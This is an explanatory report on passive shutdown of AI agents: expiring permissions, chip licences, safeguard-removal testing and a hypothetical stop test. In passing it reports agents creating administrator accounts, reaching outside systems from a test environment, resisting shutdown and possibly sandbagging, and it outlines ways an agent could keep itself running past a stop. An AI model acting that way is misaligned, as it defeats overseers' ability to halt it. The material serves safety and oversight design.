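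The company is working on a system that would end a test if nobody answered the alert. Its eventual aim is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). This could remove hours of delay, but a program would still have to command the stop. It would do so only after a monitor had raised an alarm, whereas a permission that expires unless renewed needs no alarm. In Anthropic's three incidents, no such alarm reached the company while the agents were running.

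## Chips and permissions that stop working unless renewed

For years, software companies have used credentials that expire unless renewed, such as the hourly mail-server key in the first section. Researchers have designed a version for AI chips, which would stop computing when their licences ran out.

### Software credentials that expire

A program that uses an online service usually presents an access token, a piece of data that shows what the program may do. Many tokens last an hour or less. Some carry an expiry time and a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The service can therefore reject an expired token without contacting the issuer. Cancelling one of these tokens early is harder, because an administrator has to notify every service that accepts it.

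Expiry limits the damage from theft, because a stolen token that works for an hour is much less dangerous than a password that works until somebody changes it. It protects less against an agent that has created an administrator account, as OpenAI's agents did, because the agent may then be able to issue itself new tokens.

Renewal is often automatic. A long task would fail if its token expired halfway through, so developers commonly give the agent a second, longer-lived credential that it uses to get new tokens. The agent then keeps its access for as long as the second credential lasts. Expiry works as a passive stop only if renewal comes from a system the agent can't reach, and if the agent can't alter the service's clock or the software that checks the token.

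An agent can't produce another command without its language model, so it is better to let the token for the model expire than the key to a single tool such as email. This works when a company rents the model over the internet. An agent with a copy of the model on machines that don't check tokens could keep working after the token expired, but it would still need chips to run the copy.

### How a chip licence would work

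Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes how AI chips could be made to depend on regular permission from a regulator. The licence is "offline" because the chip can check it without a network connection. It is a small file containing the chip's ID, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The regulator signs the file with a private key, and the owner loads it onto the chip. The rest happens inside the chip:

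1. At start-up, the chip checks that the licence has the right ID, a higher number than any licence used before, a reasonable allowance and a valid signature. The regulator's public key is in the chip's firmware, its built-in software.
2. If the licence passes, the chip records its number, so that nobody can use it twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
3. The meter counts down as the chip works.
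4. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If there is none, it reports an error and does no more computing until it gets one.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second would use them up in just under a week:

10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹ per second) ≈ 590,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

Halving the chip's speed would make the licence last twice as long, because the meter counts cycles rather than days. A fixed end date would require a reliable clock, which *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists as a requirement for time-dependent rules. For stopping a runaway agent, the counter has the advantage of capping how much computing the agent can do after renewals end.

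Some versions slow a chip down instead of halting it when its licence expires. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also allows this. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a RAND scheme that cuts an expired chip's performance to 1%. That would make a smuggled chip almost worthless, but it is a poor way to stop an AI agent, because a data centre with 10,000 expired chips could still do as much work as 100 licensed ones.

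### Moving the check into the hardware

A firmware licence is quick to introduce but relatively easy to attack. Petrie acknowledges that attackers could physically tamper with it, though the equipment might be expensive and the method hard to repeat on thousands of chips. Chips already have counters that could serve as meters, but Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined attacker, because chipmakers designed them for finding faults and left them accessible through firmware.

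In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each new chip. Each block generates a random number, and the authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so old licences can't be reused. Each block also keeps a usage allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on, rises when a valid licence arrives and falls with each operation. When the allowance is zero, the block stops a small but essential part of the chip's work, such as directing data one way or the other.

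Petrie calls this a "deadman's switch", a device that stops a machine when its operator lets go. The design needs no "off" signal because nobody can reliably send one to chips that are in an unknown place and disconnected from the internet. Each block would need about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up around 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control.

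*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a separate "guarantee processor", sealed with the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. Everything going to or from the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could enforce more detailed rules than a time limit. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also disable the chip permanently. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, see the design's most distinctive advantages in international governance. A single processor is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but Ansari notes that it is also a single point of failure and that nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.

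### What exists in late 2026

Working demonstrations have been small. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and the start-up Mithril Security built a system for leasing an AI model to a customer who couldn't copy it or remove its off-switch. The institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) says the system ran on ordinary Intel processors and was not ready for use, partly because of known hardware attacks. The off-switch was a button, so it was a commanded stop rather than a passive one.

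The 2026 forum post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports that researchers demonstrated an early prototype of a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee in November 2024, and that such projects received about $4 million in funding that month. The post found no active projects of this kind, although start-ups were working on tamper protection. In April 2026, Ansari rated off-switches built into chips as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

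Several of the components are already in commercial use. The H100 checks that its firmware is genuine and blocks older versions, and Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock. The hard parts are making the check withstand a determined attacker and renewing licences for very large numbers of chips.

| Arrangement | Where the check happens | Status in late 2026 | Main weakness |
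|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived software credential | The service the agent uses | In everyday use | The agent may renew it or find another |
| Firmware licence | Built-in software on the chip | Design only | Physical tampering, flaws in the firmware |
| Security blocks | Thousands of circuits across the chip | Design only | Available only on new chips |
| Guarantee processor | Sealed unit beside the chip | Early prototype | Single point of failure |

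### American law so far

Members of Congress have focused on where chips are rather than how long they may run. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop smuggling, chiefly to China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) describes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips, which the department could choose from a list that includes location signals and periodic inspections. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would allow the department to require a report when a mechanism fails to give confirmation.

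In July the bill was expected to go into the Senate's annual defence bill with two other chip measures, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article posted by Senator Banks's office. It was still under negotiation in mid-November, and Rehman expected the final text in December.

The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

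On 30 November Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool proves a chip's identity and location and covers more than 100,000 chips, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. It was optional at launch (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*), and Nvidia stressed then that it contained no "kill switch" (Wccftech, *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location*, 2025).

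A chip in the wrong country might therefore prompt an investigation, but it would keep working. Location checks could still lead to licensing, because both need a way to verify a chip's identity. Ansari describes a proposal to combine the two by disabling any chip whose location nobody can verify.

### How passive is a licence?

When a licence expires, the chip stops passively, without a shutdown command that an agent could block to keep running. An agent that cuts its chips off from the licence issuer eventually stops itself. Petrie's 2025 design treats everything outside the security blocks as untrusted, so an agent that controlled the surrounding computer could delay a licence but not forge one.

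The check is less passive than the expansion of hot steel at EBR-II. Circuits have to verify a signature, keep a count and stop the chip from working when the count reaches zero. They need electricity, but a power failure also stops the chip, and in the 2025 design the allowance is zero when power returns. A fault in these circuits is more dangerous than a power failure because it could let the chip run indefinitely. Thousands of blocks protect against scattered faults but not against a design flaw they all share, so Petrie suggests putting several different designs on each chip.

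Whether the shutdown is passive also depends on who or what renews the licence. In a 2024 paper, Petrie says regulators could halt chips in an emergency "simply by not re-issuing new licenses". But if a server renews licences automatically, somebody still has to notice the danger and intervene, so the stop is commanded and takes effect only after a delay. If a person has to approve every renewal, the chips stop unless that person acts.

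Even a renewal requirement protects mainly against a controller who is absent, unreachable or cut off, and much less against one who is mistaken. The OpenAI staff who dismissed the June alert would presumably also have renewed the test's licence. An agent could also deceive the people who approve renewals, which may be much easier than tampering with a chip.

Spare licences can delay a chip's shutdown. Petrie's firmware design would ideally store several licences on a chip to avoid interruptions, so an owner could build up a stockpile. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that an owner has used existing licences before they issue more.

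After the chips stop, any programs that an agent has scheduled on ordinary processors would still run, because they need no AI licence.

### Objections and replies

The people who issue licences would have a lot of power. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which applies offline licences to AI agents already in use, treats whoever holds the signing key as the governing authority. Ansari thinks many countries would refuse to let one party disable their chips remotely.

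Petrie responds by proposing to divide the key, for example by requiring signatures from two thirds of the approved regulators. With nine regulators, a thief would need six keys to forge a licence. But any four regulators could stop the chips by refusing to sign. That would help them halt a dangerous AI system, but a minority could still cut off a country that depends on the chips. Ansari found no prototype of multi-party control over training runs, and no settled answer to what should happen when one party fails to respond.

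Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", arguing that these would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). A licence check needn't be a secret backdoor, because its design can be public and the chip can work without a remote connection. In Petrie's main design, the check also contains no secret to steal. But anyone who destroyed every copy of the signing key could still disable the chips permanently. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the key in several places, and using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from a theft.

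Accidental outages are also a serious risk. A network failure could prevent renewals, or a defective block could stop a legitimate user's work. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, which would give staff time to restore the connection or deliver new licences on a storage device. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also suggests physical delivery. Longer licences make outages less likely but give a runaway agent more time before its chips stop. A hospital or power company that relied on AI could also be harmed when its chips stopped as designed, much as fail-safe logic probably cut off cooling to Fukushima's Unit 1.

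Millions of existing chips have no such feature. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware update could reach some of them within a year. Regulators could require owners to install it, or manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. More secure hardware would take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop it and another four years to deploy it widely.

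Rapid growth would help, because old chips make up a shrinking share of the total. Petrie cites an estimate that the computing power of Nvidia's installed chips doubles every ten months. If that continued for four years and every new chip had the feature, the total would grow by a factor of about 28:

2^(48/10) ≈ 28

Chips without the feature would then provide less than 4% of total computing power. But they would still provide as much as all of Nvidia's installed chips do today, minus any that had worn out, and an agent that could reach them could use them without a licence.

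## Testing AI models with their safeguards removed

An unlicensed chip matters much less if the model running on it can't do serious harm. Developers test whether a model can by removing its safeguards and measuring what it is able to do. This is the closest equivalent in AI testing to bypassing the normal trips at EBR-II.

Developers usually protect language models against misuse in two ways. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they run separate programs, called classifiers, that block dangerous questions and answers. A classifier is an active safety system, so it protects only where it is running. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on the platforms its contractors used to give feedback on models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Roughly 50,000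 people had access through these platforms.

### The argument from inability

*Safety Cases* (2024) presents a version of what researchers call an inability argument, in which a model is safe if it is too weak to cause a disaster even with every restriction removed. For example, a model that doesn't know how to make a weapon doesn't need a classifier to withhold the instructions.

To support the claim, testers work out how somebody could cause a disaster with an unrestricted model. They then design "proxy tasks", which are safer to test and which the model would have to be able to do before it could help cause the disaster. If the model fails these tasks even after extra training, the testers conclude that it can't help cause the disaster either. This conclusion holds only if the extra training brings out everything the model can do, later modifications don't make the model more capable,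 and the testers are about as good as real attackers at thinking of strategies.

In late 2024, *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* observed that developers' main argument for safety was that their systems were not capable of causing catastrophic harm.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

The argument matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The developer can't run a classifier on somebody else's computer or recall the copies. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

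They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they trained the model until it almost never refused requests, then trained it further in biology and hacking. They mainly compared it with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

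The released model scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After the extra training, it scored above the human expert baseline. Researchers had to remove the refusals to measure the model's ability, because a test of the released version would have measured only its willingness to answer.

The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. It was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model.

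The hacking results were weaker. Extra training made no clear difference on professional-level puzzles, and the team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve 75% of them. In five simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack without hints. The model hadn't been refusing these tasks before the extra training, and it failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches.

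OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisers concluded that even the altered model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models, since an attacker could use one of those instead. On most of the biology tests, another open model scored about as well as the released gpt-oss.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledged several limits to their study. Their training data was fairly small and their tools were basic, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model. They did not try restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also did not give the rival models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. Finally, they pointed out a weakness in comparing a new model with its rivals. If every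 developer shows only that its new model is slightly more dangerous than the last, a series of releases could become very risky without any single one looking reckless.

The study was a fair attempt to test the worst case rather than the model as released, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result. But it showed only that the model scored below a threshold, and the model had plenty of relevant knowledge. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biological data in training, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction.

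### Leaving the knowledge out

A much more thorough filter might create a real gap in what a model knows. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models differed only in that some were trained without documents containing two or more terms from a list associated with biological threats. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of all documents.

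The team measured the gap with a public set of questions about biology that relates to weapons but is not itself dangerous. Anyone who always picked the longest answer would score 46% on the original multiple-choice version, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also ran a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. Guessing would score about 25% on either version. The table gives the results published on EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* page, along with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

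| Model | Biothreat questions, multiple choice | Biothreat questions, options hidden | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strict filter, relaxed in the last stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Strict filter throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| No filter, knowledge suppressed afterwards | 27.4% | 24.4% | 42.7% |

In the last row, the team used "circuit-breaking" with a related technique to disrupt a finished model's processing of the forbidden subject. On these scores, this suppression looks like the best protection. The team then trained the models on about 300 million tokens of papers about the forbidden subject, in up to 10,000 steps. The suppressed model soon returned to the level of the unfiltered one, while the filtered models improved but stayed noticeably below it. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid the suppression, but the filtered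 models learned nothing relevant from that text.

The study's most useful result for safety testers is that two models that showed equally little knowledge in an ordinary test differed greatly after being tampered with.

The retraining was still small, at about one token for every 1,800 in the original training, and took around 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can do this much could cheaply continue for longer. They expect good training material to be the bottleneck, because the public question set and its papers cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a plainer account of the work, claims only "tamper-resistance" and not robustness, because the organisation does not expect the gap to survive unlimited training on good data.

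It was much easier to bridge the gap by putting the relevant information in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the right one. Circuit-breaking helped defend against this, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and supplied text.

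O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model adds little. That is reasonable when a person is doing the work, but less reassuring when an agent with a web browser is doing it. The agent can look up what it lacks and act on it without anyone else having to understand the paper, so a missing fact protects against the agent only if it can't find that fact elsewhere.

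### Later results on filtering

Research in 2026 has both strengthened and qualified these findings. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering by suppressing medicine, a stand-in for hazardous subjects, while the model was still learning. Restoring a 1-billion-parameter model's knowledge of medical papers then took more than 20 times as much text as with filtering alone.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested pretraining data filtering on protein models, which learn from biological sequences and are usually open-weight. Developers have sometimes cited filtering as evidence that such models are safe to release. The institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that filtering removed the targeted ability and left others intact, but the effect did not necessarily last after further training. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering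 in Bio-Foundation Models* warns that harmful knowledge may persist inside Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers left many viruses out of the training data, and that common techniques can recover it.

Limited evidence suggests that filtering has a greater effect on larger models, although a more capable model might be expected to fill such gaps more easily by reasoning from what it does know. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced performance on the missing subject more in larger language models. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the biggest commercial models.

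### Helpful-only models

Developers now routinely test a "helpful-only" version of each of their most capable models, which has not learned to refuse. In a 2025 trial, Anthropic gave contractors up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) found no comparable trial at six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

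Anthropic did much of its biological testing of Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026 on an earlier "helpful-only" version, trained not to refuse, because the finished model's refusals would have lowered its scores. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous biology, though Anthropic doesn't think this changed its conclusions. Anthropic also found faults in the model's scientific reasoning. These may have been worse in the helpful-only version, so the tests could have understated what the released model can do. Unlike bypassing a trip at EBR-II, which left the core unchanged, training a model not to refuse can change other things about it.

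Testers also remove safeguards one layer at a time. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) covers several versions of OpenAI's latest flagship model, including one without its biological classifiers and one with no biological safeguards at all. The model always refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening when every safeguard was on, but an early version rarely refused when the classifiers were off. Its trained refusals were largely missing, which tests of the complete product would not have revealed because the classifiers masked the problem. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request.

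### Why inability is getting harder to show

The clumsiness that limited gpt-oss at hacking also makes a model worse at ordinary programming, so every developer wants to fix it. An inability argument based on general weakness therefore becomes less convincing as models improve, even if nobody sets out to teach them anything dangerous.

In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues found that every model they had evaluated was meaningfully below OpenAI's "High" level for hacking. About a year later, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out its forthcoming Astra model reaching "Critical", the level above High. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra, and its safety overview stresses that the model handles harmful requests much more safely than its predecessor did, which does not mean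 the model is unable to cause harm.

In biology, Anthropic activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. By September 2026, Mythos 5.1 had scored 0.58 on a test of practical virology problems on which experts averaged 0.22.

Developers have not abandoned the argument altogether. They still use it for the most demanding abilities.

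| Possible harm | Model | Developer's position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Helping novices make a known biological or chemical weapon | Mythos 5.1 | Assumes the ability and relies on safeguards |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop a new one | Mythos 5.1 | Argues inability, with some uncertainty, and adds safeguards |
| Automating AI research | Mythos 5.1 | Argues inability |
| Hacking at the Critical level | GPT-6 Astra | Could not rule out the ability |
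| Running an influence campaign unaided | Mythos 5.1 | Calls its test inconclusive |

The case about rare experts depends heavily on judgement. Anthropic cites the model's shortage of new ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take expertise to catch. Of three chemists who rated its help, two compared it to a knowledgeable expert and the third rated it zero. In a separate exercise, teams of biologists used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably distinguish specialists' plans from generalists', which suggests that the model already makes up for some missing expertise. Specialists still spotted technical problems that it missed.

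A proxy task stops being useful once models succeed at it, because their success neither proves that they can do the real task nor gives evidence that they can't. Epoch AI found that models rapidly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk. Anthropic's influence test has the same problem. According to Anthropic, the helpful-only version of its earlier Opus 5 was "well below" the necessary ability. Mythos 5.1 scored in the range associated with harmful manipulation, but the test used simulated people.

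Developers can respond with harder tests, but these take time to build and may not convince outsiders. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk of automated research and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. In August, Anthropic said it was less confident about an unreleased model because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that biological assessments were flawed even earlier, because they relied too heavily on the assumption that making weapons requires hands-on skill. A model that recognises a test, as some do in shutdown experiments, might also hide what it can do, although Anthropic's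 monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sign of this.

General release of the strongest models now depends mainly on safeguards. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but only vetted organisations can use Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable's strong safeguards in hacking and biology allow the company to offer it to everyone. In reactor terms, Anthropic has moved from claiming that the hazard is absent to relying on active systems that must work every time.

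### A missing ability is not a stop

If a model really lacks a dangerous ability, it has something similar to what the IAEA calls inherent safety, but only against a single hazard. The EBR-II engineers watched a running reactor shut down, whereas these AI tests measure what a model can do and don't show that it would stop. The email agent described at the start could know no virology and still send 400 messages a minute until somebody ended its process.

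Filtering probably wouldn't make a model more willing to stop, either. O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering seems to work for precise scientific knowledge but not for tendencies such as producing toxic language, perhaps because a tendency doesn't depend on particular facts. In Palisade's experiments, models needed only ordinary programming skill to resist shutdown, and developers wouldn't remove that skill from an agent meant to write software.

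Testing a capable model without its safeguards can also create the danger that the test is meant to measure, as happened in OpenAI's and Anthropic's hacking tests, where the models were capable enough to do damage. Before removing the safeguards, testers need a reliable way to stop the model, as the EBR-II team had with its special scram.

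## A worked test for stopping an AI agent without its cooperation

Several laws and proposals require, or would require, companies to be able to stop an AI system. Judging by their published texts and summaries, none requires a company to show in advance that it can stop a system that doesn't cooperate.

### What the rules require

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, applies to high-risk AI systems, which include some systems for identifying people from a distance. It requires providers to give the people overseeing such a system a way to interrupt it, through a stop button or similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". This wording implies that a system can also halt in an unsafe state. But the article doesn't define a safe state, applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and doesn't require anyone to demonstrate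 the halt. A button that only sends the system a message could apparently qualify, as long as the system stops in response.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its in-house AI in September 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, 2026). The 37-page draft is meant to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). This is a demanding standard for shutdown that relies on the model's cooperation, but it offers no protection against a model that breaks it.

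The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) deals more directly with the means of stopping an AI system. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing. They would have to "maintain a technical capability" to stop the model from running, cut off its users and shut the system down. After an incident, such as interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown and would then verify that the company had complied. Violating an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

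The bill therefore checks the switch only after an emergency, without requiring a company to test it beforehand. The department's standards for shutting systems down would be voluntary. The bill also excuses any technical defect that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. On a plain reading, a company could learn during an emergency that its switch didn't work, repair it in that time and have committed no violation. Events during structured testing don't count as incidents, which helps testers because a company wouldn't have to report an agent that resisted a staged stop.

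Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in late July, after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). The bill was still in committee in mid-September.

Three broader bills would create a federal regulator for the most capable models, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain:

- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The Commerce Secretary would gain the power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.
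- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards and would rely on independent verifiers. In the July version, which Rep. Trahan's office (2026) summarised, the regulator would license these verifiers, and developers would publish risk assessments and report serious incidents.

None of the three seems to specify a shutdown test, though a regulator could include one in SAFE's safety standards or require one before approving a release under MONITOR. External safety auditors may soon be available to observe the test, because the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire them. American reactor rules already require a designer to demonstrate each novel safety feature before a plant can get an operating licence.

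### A service that needs permission every minute

The following test is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent that answers customers' emails and updates their accounts. Each copy can act only while it holds a valid permission, which expires after 60 seconds. Mark Nitzberg, who directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, suggested to Hall a similar arrangement for data centre chips: "Every minute, some message must come in." If no message arrives, the chip stops working.

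A program called the issuer runs on its own machines and signs the permissions. Another program, the gateway, stands between the agents and everything they use, including the language model, the mail server and the customer database. The gateway checks each permission's signature and expiry time, and blocks every request from a copy whose permission has run out. It must also block requests when it can't read the time or complete the check. Letting requests through whenever something breaks would spare customers interruptions during small faults, but operators could not then rely on the gateway to stop the agents.

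As with any expiring credential, this works only if the agents can't reach the signing key or change the gateway's software or clock. A less obvious mistake is to renew a permission whenever a program reports that it is working properly, because an agent could then keep itself running by sending good reports. In this service, staff approve renewals at the start of each shift, and the agents stop if nobody does. Nothing an agent writes can affect the renewals.

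The agents must not be able to start work elsewhere either. Every program they start has to run behind the same gateway and under the same permission, and the gateway refuses requests to open outside accounts or rent other machines. These restrictions work like the proposed four-cent limit on EBR-II's control rods, and they too have a drawback. For example, an agent could no longer schedule a reminder on an outside server, so the company would have to provide its own calendar behind the gateway.

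### Running the test

1. **Isolate a few copies.** Three copies work for invented customers on a closed network. A separate team tries to find a way out of the network before the agents start.
2. **Test the breaker.** An independent switch can cut the electricity to the test machines. It has its own wiring and operator, and the team tries it on running copies first.
3. **Predict the result.** The team writes down when each copy should stop and how many more actions the copies should take.
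4. **Remove the other stops.** Staff delete every instruction to accept shutdown and turn off the monitors that would automatically end a program. They leave the recording equipment on.
5. **Withhold renewal.** At a random time, staff switch off the issuer without telling the agents.
6. **Keep watching.** Instruments outside the agents' control record every action for three days, in case an agent restarts.
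7. **Enlarge the test.** The team compares the result with the prediction, explains any difference, and only then moves on to 30 copies, 300 and finally 1,000.

The tests follow the same order as those at EBR-II, where staff worked up from mild tests to more severe ones and kept a special scram in reserve. If the breaker trips, the run doesn't count as a pass.

At least some of the copies should have instructions to keep working by any means available, because an agent that gives up as soon as it notices a problem provides no evidence about the gateway. Instructions may not be enough, since a model may refuse to resist or make only a weak attempt. The team should also test a version trained to resist, and have human attackers use the same connections as the agents.

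The team can look for escape routes by planting bait, such as a working password for an outside cloud account in a file the agents can read. If anyone logs in to that account during the test, the isolation has failed, even if every copy later stops on time. Isolation needs close testing because OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from a test environment meant to contain them.

The EBR-II team took other precautions that would be useful here. Before each reactor startup, Planchon and colleagues ran the pumps down to check that the pumps and their controllers behaved as assumed in the prediction. Staff also rehearsed the written procedures by walking through them in the plant. For this service, the equivalent of the pump check would be to let some permissions expire with no agents attached and confirm that the gateway refuses them.

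Planchon and colleagues also chose one severe test to represent many faults. Stopping the secondary flow completely covered failures of various pumps, valves and controllers that could keep heat from leaving the pool. Switching off the issuer similarly represents many faults, because renewals end whether the issuer has crashed, the network has failed or the staff have gone home. But it doesn't cover the case where an attacker takes over the issuer and keeps the renewals going.

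### How many more actions to expect

Suppose each copy takes 0.5 actions per second, and different copies renew at different times. When the issuer goes off, a copy has between 0 and 60 seconds left, or 30 on average. The expected total is

1,000 copies × 0.5 actions per second × 30 seconds = 15,000 actions

If every copy had renewed just before the cutoff, the total would be 30,000. That is the maximum only if no copy can exceed 0.5 actions per second. An agent that noticed a missing renewal might hurry to finish, so the gateway has to enforce that limit.

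At full scale, about 95% of runs should give a total within 550 of 15,000, because the copies renew independently and their differences mostly average out. A total of 18,000 would need explaining, even though it is far below the maximum. One possibility is that the copies had been renewing 12 seconds early. They would then have had between 12 and 60 seconds left, an average of 36, which gives 18,000 actions.

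With only three copies, the expected total is 45, and anything from about 15 to 75 would be unremarkable. Small runs can show that the gateway blocks expired permissions, but they give little information about the average. Staggering the renewals makes the test much more informative, because if all 1,000 copies renewed at the same instant, even a full-scale run could give any total up to 30,000.

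### Choosing the interval

As with chip licences, a shorter interval means fewer further actions but a more fragile service.

| Permission lasts | Average further actions | Maximum further actions | Renewals per day | Copies stopped by a 20-second issuer fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2,500 | 5,000 | 8.6 million | 1,000 |
| 60 seconds | 15,000 | 30,000 | 1.4 million | about 333 |
| 10 minutes | 150,000 | 300,000 | 144,000 | about 33 |
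| 1 hour | 900,000 | 1.8 million | 24,000 | about 6 |

If one renewal in a million were lost, a 60-second interval would wrongly stop between one and two copies a day, and a 10-second interval would wrongly stop nearly nine. If the copies renewed with 12 seconds to spare, they could keep running through a 12-second fault, but there would be 3,000 more actions on average after a real cutoff.

Even the one-hour interval compares well with a slow commanded stop. OpenAI's responders took five and a half hours to act on the 19 July alert, and in that time the 1,000 copies in this example would take about 10 million actions.

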